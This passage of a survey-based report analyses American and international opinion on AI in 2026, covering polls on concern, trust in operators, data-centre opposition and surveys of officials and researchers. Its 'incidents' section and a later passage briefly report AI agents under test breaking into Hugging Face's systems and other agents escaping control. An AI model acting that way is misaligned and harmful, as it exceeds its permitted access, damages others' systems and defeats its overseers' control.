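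AI became a more prominent issue during 2026. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise it, though still behind inflation and the economy. Much of the attention went to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them helped shape important races in November. Large majorities of voters in the exit polls used in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) opposed building data centres in their own communities. But this opposition may have more to do with electricity bills than with superintelligence, so the election is poor evidence that control of advanced AI has become a voting issue.

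### What has changed since 2018

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then based at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Forty-one per cent supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% agreed that robots and AI need careful management. The gap between this 41% and the 9% who were more excited than concerned in 2026 does not show that support collapsed, because someone can support developing a technology and still worry about it. The 2018 survey does show that the wish for careful management is older than chatbots and does not depend on hostility to AI.

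The best record of how opinion has changed is Pew Research Center's question on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share who said "more concerned" each year, counting independents who lean towards a party as members of that party.

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
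|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% |

Nearly all of the national increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was reaching a mass audience and rival companies were releasing their own chatbots. Concern rose by about 14 points in both parties, which suggests that people were reacting to the technology or to news about it, not to their own politicians. Roser points out that Pew used a longer description of AI in 2021 than it does now, but this cannot explain a jump that came two years later.

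Quinnipiac recorded a later rise with a different question. In March 2026, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Pew's figure rose by only two points between 2025 and 2026. Pew's middle answer may explain some of the difference, since people can become more pessimistic and still say they are equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac asked people to judge whether AI would do more good or more harm.

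### Did the incidents of 2026 matter?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reports of other agents escaping control followed over the summer, as did warnings from the heads of AI companies. If such events change public opinion as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident briefly did, polls from September and October should show it.

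General pessimism did not rise. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 55% in March. With samples of 1,397 people in March and 1,202 in September, the margin of error on the change is nearly five points. The true change could therefore be anything from a seven-point fall to a three-point rise, but a large rise is very unlikely. Reuters/Ipsos asked more directly about loss of control. In October, 62% of voters thought AI could threaten humankind, about the same share as in August 2025.

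Some more specific views did shift. Navigator Research found that the share wanting more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters opposed letting AI choose targets for military strikes, up from 49% in August 2025. Neither pollster published figures from just before the July break-in, so these increases may have begun before it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid rise in concern around September. Concern could have risen even if few people changed sides, because those who already thought AI could escape control may have come to see the danger as more serious.

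The incidents may have affected public opinion less than a reactor accident would because they harmed computer systems and companies, not people who could be seen on television. Many Americans also believed already that AI could get out of control, much as most viewers of *The Day After* already expected a nuclear war. The incidents could still have a delayed effect, since Dutch attitudes to nuclear power were most hostile nineteen months after Chernobyl.

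### Party lines and age

The share of Americans who told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI was the same in 2023 and 2026, but the partisan gap reversed. Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2023 and seven points less likely in 2026. Kahan's team found the same pattern in its nanotechnology experiment. Since 2023, the share who were mainly concerned has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It has hardly changed among moderates in either party.

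Elite cues are a plausible cause. President Trump has promoted AI and called warnings about it a "hoax". People with strong party loyalties are the most likely to follow such cues. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. But Republican concern had already fallen by four points in 2024, before he returned to office, and no experiment has separated his influence from that of other news. Democrats may also be reacting to his administration more than to the technology.

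How divided the parties appear depends on the question.

| What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control (AI Policy Institute, June) | 84% | 83% | 1 point |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| Support stricter regulation (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
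| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| The federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI (ABC/Washington Post, October) | 80% | 54% | 26 points |

The AI Policy Institute's opt-in sample cannot be the main reason for its small partisan gap, because when it asked whether people were more excited or more concerned, Democrats led by nine points, close to Pew's seven in the same month. For its control question, the institute asked whether people agreed with a principle that few in any party would reject. The ABC question invited people to judge a Republican administration. The gaps are larger in the autumn polls than in June, but no pollster here asked the same question both times, so the table doesn't show that the parties moved apart over the summer.

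Supporters of the two parties are clearly starting to disagree about pace and seriousness. So far they still agree on control, with similar shares of each telling AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control. Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party on the issue, compared with 49% in the ABC poll. Some of the difference is probably because AP-NORC also let people say they trusted both equally.

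Polls conflict on whether older or younger people worry more about AI. The AI Policy Institute found concern rising from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over, and called this the widest demographic split in its study. Yet in the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and AP-NORC also found that young people worried more about the pace of AI than people over 60 did. The ABC and AP-NORC polls deserve more weight because they used random samples. Insincere answers are a particular problem among young people in opt-in polls. Roser mentions one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

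Young people's views have also been changing. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports rising concern among adults under 30 on Pew's repeated question. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% between 2025 and 2026, with an especially large drop among those aged 18 to 29. An older poll that found young people less worried may therefore have been right at the time. Young Americans use AI a good deal, but familiarity has not reassured them, and many expect AI to shrink the job market they are entering.

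### Britain, continental Europe, China and elsewhere

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea. Pew extended its work to 37 countries in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mixture of excitement and concern about AI overall, but pessimism about its effects on jobs and inequality. Fear for jobs therefore seems more widespread than general pessimism about AI.

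British opinion is cautious and has moved towards regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, both research bodies, reported in 2025 that 72% of the British public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% in 2022–23. In a later survey of more than 2,000 British adults about AI in public services, 53% thought it could make services faster, but only 10% wanted the government to introduce it as quickly as possible, according to TechRadar's *Citizens want the benefits of AI*. Pega, which sells software to governments, published that survey. Its questions were about forms and benefit claims, so the answers provide little evidence of attitudes towards superintelligence.

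A Eurobarometer survey published in 2025 found that 62% of European Union citizens viewed robots and AI at work positively, while 84% thought AI there needed careful management. A similar share, 82%, wanted careful management in the American survey of 2018, although the European question was about workplaces. Europeans and Americans may therefore differ more in how they feel about AI than in whether they want rules for it.

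China is the clearest contrast with the United States. Edelman, a public relations firm that runs an annual trust survey, reported in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Online samples in China include too many educated city dwellers, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. These problems could well exaggerate the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all 40 points. People who trust AI also do not necessarily oppose rules for it, since they may trust it because they expect the state to control it.

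These differences matter because a joint programme would need support in several countries at once. Warnings that persuade Americans may sound exaggerated in South Korea or China, where fewer people start out worried. Governments there might find it easier to defend shared safety rules as a way to make a welcome technology reliable, which is closer to how South Korean officials once presented nuclear power.

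## Whom people trust to run a programme, and where they accept its sites

People who cannot judge a technology themselves often rely on whether they trust those who manage it. Most Americans want somebody to oversee advanced AI, but a government cannot tell from this which body to put in charge, because that majority may split into several minorities when a pollster names particular operators.

### The RAND survey

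The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked the same 2,000 American adults both questions in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports their answers. Respondents first rated how important it was for "a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organisation, to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human ability. Forty-eight per cent gave the highest rating, 10, and 78% gave at least 6.

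The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could pick one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans are broadly open to arrangements that involve more than one actor or nation.

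That majority is of a smaller group than the full sample. If three in ten people had answered "none of the above", for example, half of the rest would be only 35% of the sample. The two partnerships are also very different. A multinational partnership shares power between countries, but a public-private one could be entirely American, so someone who chose the public-private option has not endorsed international control.

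Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is plausible, since nobody had told respondents what a multinational partnership would do or who would belong to it. But the list had no "don't know" option, so people with no opinion had to give the same answer as people who distrusted every operator listed. A good proposal might win over the first group, but it would be less likely to persuade the second.

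### What the regression shows

To find out who preferred which operator, Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression. This method compares the odds of choosing each answer with the odds of choosing a baseline answer, in this case "none of the above". A coefficient gives the change in the logarithm of those odds when a rating rises by one point and the other predictors stay the same. For the importance of monitoring and the choice of a multinational partnership, the coefficient was 0.208. One extra point therefore multiplies the odds by

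e^0.208 ≈ 1.23,

and five extra points multiply them by

e^(5 × 0.208) ≈ 2.83.

The figure of 2.83 multiplies the odds of choosing a multinational partnership, not the probability. Suppose that one in five of the people who chose either the partnership or "none of the above" chose the partnership. The odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 2.83 gives about 0.71, so the share choosing the partnership would rise from 20% to about 41%. Multiplying the 20% directly would wrongly give 57%.

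The same calculation for the other coefficients gives the multipliers below. A dash means that the effect was not statistically significant.

| Answer, compared with "none of the above" | Monitoring rated 5 points more important | 5 points more concern about China leading in AI | US leadership rated 5 points more important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 2.83 | – | 2.25 |
| US government | 1.74 | 1.96 | 3.17 |
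| Public-private partnership | – | – | 3.49 |
| Private firms | 0.62 | 1.72 | 2.36 |
| Foreign government | 0.16 | – | 3.35 |
| No oversight necessary | 0.21 | – | 3.80 |

People who valued monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership or the US government. Those concerned about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Those who wanted the United States to lead were more likely to choose each of the operators, even a foreign government, so this view mainly predicted whether people chose any operator rather than "none of the above". This may be because people with strong views on AI both give high ratings and have an operator in mind.

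Many people worry about both safety and China. If one person rates both the importance of monitoring and their concern about China five points higher than another person does, their odds of choosing the US government are 3.42 times as high (e^(5 × 0.246)), and their odds of choosing a multinational partnership are at most about 2.8 times as high.

Sargent and colleagues also write that concern for monitoring was associated with support for multinational governance even among people who saw AI as a national competition. Their regression cannot show this because it has no term that lets the effect of one rating depend on another. The estimated effect of concern for monitoring is therefore the same for people who fear China and people who do not.

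Another difficulty is that the paper uses a question about operating AI to draw conclusions about overseeing it. Sargent and colleagues asked about operation because they thought people would find it easier to think about than governance. But a company can run a nuclear reactor while a government agency inspects it, and people may accept the company only because of the inspections. The survey is therefore better evidence of whom people trust to run a programme than of whom they trust to regulate one.

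Telling people more about AI may not make them less worried about China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, in the same survey, people who knew AI applications well were about as concerned about China leading in AI as people who did not. Their concern seems to come from their general view of China, which a joint project that included China would have to overcome.

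### What a "CERN for AI" would ask people to trust

The words "multinational partnership" could describe bodies with very different powers. One possibility is an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would keep a register of approved operators and visit the sites where they train AI systems. Another is a jointly funded "CERN for AI", which might run the most advanced systems itself.

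Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a more modest version, a laboratory that would study AI safety without necessarily building AI systems. Governments would pay for its data centres and researchers. Its weak point is that it would also need privileged access to companies' models and training data. Companies want to keep their methods secret, and the laboratory might leak any models it copied. The public would have to trust the laboratory to judge the companies fairly while depending on them for information.

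A laboratory that ran the leading systems would not depend on companies in that way, but people would have to trust it with the systems and accept how it made decisions. Chatham House explains that at CERN each member state has one vote and the council decides by simple majority. Under the same rule, the other members could outvote the United States on the use of technology that American companies had developed.

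### Cooperation, until it costs control

Americans lean towards international cooperation on AI, but much of that support depends on what they think they would have to give up. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, asked 2,036 people online in January and February 2026 to choose between competing principles. Its report, *AI Governance*, shows that they preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence to full American control by 49% to 41%. Republicans were the only group to prefer national control. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), support for international cooperation was 47%, but it fell to 34% when the question said that the United States would have to cede control. A CERN-style vote would require the United States to do so, as would the United Nations plan for the atomic bomb in 1946.

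Working with friendly countries is easier to accept. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 42% of Americans wanted to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few of the closest allies, and 14% alone. Only 19% of Republicans wanted to develop it alone. The survey didn't mention giving up control, and a group of allies would presumably leave out China, so the results aren't evidence of support for international control.

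There seems to be no national poll in which people are told about a government-run or joint international project to build advanced AI and asked whether they want it. Researchers have asked groups of about 40 Americans about a joint superintelligence project. Even for a perfectly random sample of that size, the margin of error is about 15 points, so we can learn almost nothing about national opinion from the answers.

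Evidence on a treaty with China is nearly as thin. The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. The poll is at least two years old, and naming the party probably lowered trust. Even if the wording were fair, distrust would not imply opposition to a treaty. Most Americans backed the nuclear freeze in 1982 while doubting that the Soviet Union would honour it.

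### Different bodies for different jobs

People's choice of institution depends heavily on the job. In the survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. For writing the rules, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together. People could give several answers, so the figures add up to more than 100%. An AI programme could also divide the work, with one body writing the rules and another running the tests.

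When companies and the government disagree about safety, more Americans want the government to decide than want the companies to. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults in which 49% gave the government the final say and 15% gave it to the companies. This preference does not reflect much confidence in the government's judgement. Asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge safety, 30% named the government, 14% named Anthropic, and a majority chose neither.

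Other polls also suggest that many people prefer the government only in comparison with technology companies. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports doubts in every age group. Harbath, in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that more voters disapproved than approved of each government use of AI in her poll, including uses in law enforcement and immigration. But in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 52% of voters called big technology companies the greater threat to the country's future, up from 35% in 2019, while 47% called big government the greater threat, down from 58%.

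Trust in companies looks higher when people don't have to give them any power. Fathom found that 61% trusted technology companies on AI, compared with 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. People may well think that companies understand AI best but still want someone else to make the final decisions. Even more people, 71%, trusted independent experts. Fathom argues for giving such experts a larger role, but Gallup's finding that 72% favoured expert testing also suggests that people trust them.

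Scientific bodies might also have an advantage as operators. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, ahead of national regulators, and technology companies came fourth. The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey is too old to measure current trust, but it is one of the few that named CERN. According to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019), 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in research organisations such as CERN to handle AI, compared with 29% for NATO. Describing a joint laboratory as scientific may therefore help its reputation as much as describing it as international.

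### Owning AI companies without running them

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-off 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, and Americans would receive dividends, voting rights and seats on company boards (Fortune, 2026). The companies would continue to develop and run their systems.

Verasight split its sample to test whether naming Sanders changed support for making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. The margin of error on that difference is slightly over five points, so naming him may have made no difference overall. Among Republicans, the figures were 59% and 48%.

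The wording that Gizmodo quotes mentions what the public would get but not objections such as the effect on investment or on pension funds that already own the shares. In Fathom's survey, 71% supported a fund to share wealth from AI with the public, but other policies for helping workers were also popular, and people didn't have to choose between them.

Half of respondents preferred public AI infrastructure, while 37% preferred to leave it to private companies. But only 36% called it very important for the government to build such infrastructure, one of the lowest ratings in the survey. More people prefer public ownership when a pollster offers the choice, but most don't consider it a priority.

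### Data centres, nearby and in general

Any operator of advanced AI, public or private, needs data centres, and Americans became much less willing to accept them during 2026. The best evidence is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports that 49% of adults opposed new data centres in their area in February and March, and 61% did when the panel was asked the same question in June and July. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. The increase was about as large among the 1,241 people who took part both times, who were most of the respondents, so a change in who answered cannot explain it.

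People turned against data centres, but their other views on AI hardly changed. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it rose from 65% to 68%. Both changes are small enough to be chance.

Polls find about as much opposition to data centres in general as to local ones, whereas many people support nuclear power but do not want a plant nearby. In early September the New York Times and Siena asked 1,503 likely voters whether they supported building AI data centres in the United States "in general", and 61% were opposed, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Other polls found similar opposition to local data centres, including those in Draeger's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction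 Halted* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

| Where the data centre would be | Pollster, 2026 | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States in general | New York Times/Siena, September | 61% | 34% |
| In your area | Annenberg, June–July | 61% | 14% |
| In your area | Fox News, June | 67% | 32% |
| In your community | Economist/YouGov, June | 60% | 24% |
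| Near where you live | Heatmap Pro/Embold, August | 75% | not reported |

Annenberg's figure for support is low partly because its answer options included a neutral one, and a quarter of respondents said they neither supported nor opposed local data centres. The New York Times and Fox polls also surveyed voters, not all adults. Measuring the effect of the words "in general" properly would require a split sample, but any large gap between national and local opposition should have been visible in these polls.

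Some opponents of data centres want limits rather than a ban. In the New York Times poll, 56% favoured limits and 38% favoured ending construction altogether. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 49% supporting construction and 47% opposing it. Opposition seems to have lasted past the November elections, since Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found a majority against local projects later that month.

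### Why people object

The main complaints are about the site and its surroundings. In the New York Times poll reported by TechRadar, 32% named water use or the environment as their biggest worry and 21% named the effect on local communities and resources. Another 18% cited a general distrust or dislike of AI.

Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reports that the share of Americans calling data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54% between January and August. The share calling them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and for the quality of life of people nearby from 30% to 49%. The August survey had 10,548 respondents, according to Financial Express' *54% of Americans now say data centers are bad for environment* (2026), so sampling error cannot account for changes this large. In rural areas, where developers plan to build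 about two-thirds of new data centres, the environmental figure rose even faster, from 32% to 50%.

A small charge can reduce support for a local data centre. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it, which suggests that the poll predates the rise in opposition. Support fell by 14 points, to 23%, if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, but only by another 11 points, to 12%, if it would add $50. People seem to object more to paying anything at all for someone else's data centre than to the amount.

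Few people said they knew a lot about data centres in a June survey reported in CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*. But more information might not help developers. In the August survey, 73% of those who had heard a lot about data centres said they would be uncomfortable with a new one in their area, compared with 66% of those who had heard a little. This does not show that information caused the discomfort, because opponents may pay more attention to the subject.

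Pew Research Center found that people who lived near a data centre had much the same views about data centres as everyone else, whereas people who live near a nuclear reactor often like it more than others do. One likely reason is that a data centre employs few people once it is running. Another is that many of the 38% of Americans who live within five miles of an operating data centre may never have noticed it.

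### Projects stopped and projects built

Many data centre projects now end after facing local opposition, although nobody knows exactly how many. The research group Data Center Watch counted 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*) and 45 worth $68 billion in the second (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*). Both counts include projects that opponents only delayed.

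Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts only cancellations. Random Lengths News reports that by the end of September it had found at least $260 billion of projects cancelled in 2026 after sustained local opposition, half of that in the third quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for that quarter, about half of Heatmap's figure. The totals are hard to estimate partly because only about 60% of projects disclose how much they plan to invest. Protests also may not have caused the cancellations that followed them, since a developer may have failed to secure electricity or finance.

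Heatmap's data suggest that developers cancelled about half of the data centre projects that met local opposition this year. Pew Research Center counted more than 3,000 operating data centres in February and at least 1,500 in development. Governments have become less welcoming since then. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had supported expansion, imposed a statewide moratorium in August, and New York also has one. In November, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban data centres.

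Some states and companies have tried to meet the objections by limiting what other customers pay for electricity. Virginia now makes data-centre companies pay for power lines that only they need, Tom's Hardware reports, and the utility Entergy claims that an agreement with Meta in Louisiana will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. The Politico poll suggests that protecting people from higher bills would prevent a large loss of support, but it would not address noise, water or the lack of jobs, which Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) lists among the reasons for local protests.

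No pollster seems to have asked whether people would accept a data centre more readily if it belonged to a public laboratory for safety research rather than a company. The worries people report about data centres suggest that this would help only a little. A laboratory's computers would need as much electricity and cooling as a company's, and fewer than one in five people named distrust of AI itself as their main worry.

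## What officials and experts think, and how far the public follows them

Officials and experts design and run safety-focused programmes, so their opinions matter even when the public is unaware of them, and matter more if voters adopt them. In surveys, American officials and AI researchers want regulation about as much as the public does, though researchers are far more hopeful about the technology. In the second half of 2026, leaders of government and industry disagreed publicly over whether to slow AI down.

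### National security officials

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Nearly nine in ten had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included retired generals and former senior directors on the National Security Council staff. The researchers sent 350 invitations, first to people in their professional networks and then to people whom respondents suggested, and offered $150 to everyone who finished. They partnered with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

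Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who already thought AI important were probably more likely to be invited to the survey and to reply. Of the respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. They were therefore a well-connected group of specialists, and their answers are weak evidence of what the typical official thinks.

The median forecast among these specialists for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Their median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty of them thought AI would never reach it.

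Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, a very wide spread for people in the same profession. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a launch event at which Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that this would happen, but the median implies that at least half of them thought it less likely than not.

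They also thought catastrophe much less likely than loss of control. While 87% put the chance of losing control of AI at 10% or more, only 26% put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050 that high. Most respondents must therefore have believed that AI could escape human control without killing that many people. Some may have been thinking of officials gradually handing decisions to software, which 39% ranked among the top three threats.

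According to the report's foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But only 56 people gave usable answers on both the risk and the acceptable level. Of these, 45% placed the risk in a higher range than their own limit and 16% placed it in the same range. The two groups total about 34 people, or three in ten of the full sample, and anyone who chose the same range twice may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit.

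The group was divided on how fast to go. Thirty-eight per cent wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed, a difference of about three people. Even so, the group was more cautious than the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means making AI systems pursue what people intend.

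Sixty-one per cent of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. But when they rated ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, international coordination came last, with 44% confident in it. Several who wrote comments preferred information-sharing between government and companies to a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which they thought would make the government more dependent on a few firms. These few comments are weak evidence, but security specialists will probably ask anyone proposing a joint international laboratory whether it would work.

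Mauro notes that the survey closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The answers therefore cannot show how that incident affected officials' opinions.

### Local politicians

Local officials have much less to do with advanced AI, but researchers surveyed them both before and after ChatGPT came out. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 524 elected county, city and township officials a set of questions in spring 2022, and asked 504 officials the same questions a year later.

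| What local officials thought | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, more than the six or so points that chance alone could produce between samples of this size. It rose most among Republicans, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, but ChatGPT and the publicity around it are the obvious explanation.

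Public concern about AI rose sharply over the same period. Officials may have followed voters, voters may have followed officials, or both may have reacted to the same product. The dates fit all three explanations, but the last needs the fewest assumptions, since few people hear what a township official thinks of AI.

Only 30% of these officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 26% answered "don't know" when asked how it would affect international conflict. Whether they were Republicans or Democrats was a better predictor of the policies they wanted than of the dangers they expected.

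### AI researchers

AI researchers are more optimistic about the technology than the public, but they too want rules for it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the views of 1,013 American experts, found through AI conferences, with those of a national sample of adults. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) put questions from British public surveys to researchers around the world.

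| View | Survey | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | Pew | 56% | 17% |
| The bigger worry is that government will regulate AI too little | Pew | 56% | 58% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | O'Donovan and colleagues | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives | O'Donovan and colleagues | under 1% | 36% |

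In the second comparison, researchers and the British public agreed that the three most likely harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. A separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. This finding fits poorly with the affect heuristic, which predicts that people who see large benefits in a technology will see smaller risks. Specialists may find it easier than others to judge risks and benefits separately.

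The data in both comparisons are older than the publication dates suggest. Pew surveyed its experts in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in June and July 2024 and used British figures from 2023. They emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed responses from 4,260 of them, about 4%. Their published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire. Three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey provides little evidence of what staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems think.

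O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers regard AI as a normal technology and that public debate pays too much attention to speculative dangers. They put most emphasis on the answers to an open question about researchers' single biggest worry. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and only 3% named existential risk.

The 3% figure supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. The coders put worries about alignment and control (another 4%) and worries about human disempowerment in two separate categories. Adding these would bring the total to up to 8%, still a small minority. More importantly, someone can worry most about fraud and still think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

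O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers for asking them to estimate the probability of human extinction, because nobody has special knowledge for making that forecast. This is a fair objection to treating the estimates as predictions. But a government deciding whether to fund a safety programme needs to know how likely experts think a disaster is, and it cannot learn that from a list of their main worries.

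### The split over AI's pace in 2026

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that by August 2026 more than a thousand researchers and engineers at leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Like the atomic scientists who campaigned in 1945, the signatories had helped to build the technology they were warning about.

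On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for an AI slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea within two days. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News) reports that he said all the country needs is a smart president.

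Trump's main argument was that the United States had to stay ahead of China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) adds that he and his allies dismissed the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, because a large company can afford safety tests that might ruin a small competitor. But some of the companies' later actions put them at a disadvantage. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training a new model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* gives the delay as at least six weeks, and Amodei said the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

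In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train successors. Hours later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Even these executives did not want AI development to stop. The L.A. Times article *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because the United States has to stay ahead of China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, told Congress that America "must win the global AI competition". Both men cited China, but Amodei wanted tighter limits on chip exports, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. Meta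 was planning to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly because it expected demand for AI to rise sharply.

The division increasingly followed party lines in government. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* describes an administration that wanted companies to regulate themselves, and several Democrats who wanted safeguards or a halt to new data centres. The Democrats' victories in November made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. Voters therefore heard conflicting advice from people they might trust. For example, many of Musk's admirers also admire Trump, but Musk sided with Amodei.

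### Receiving a message and accepting it

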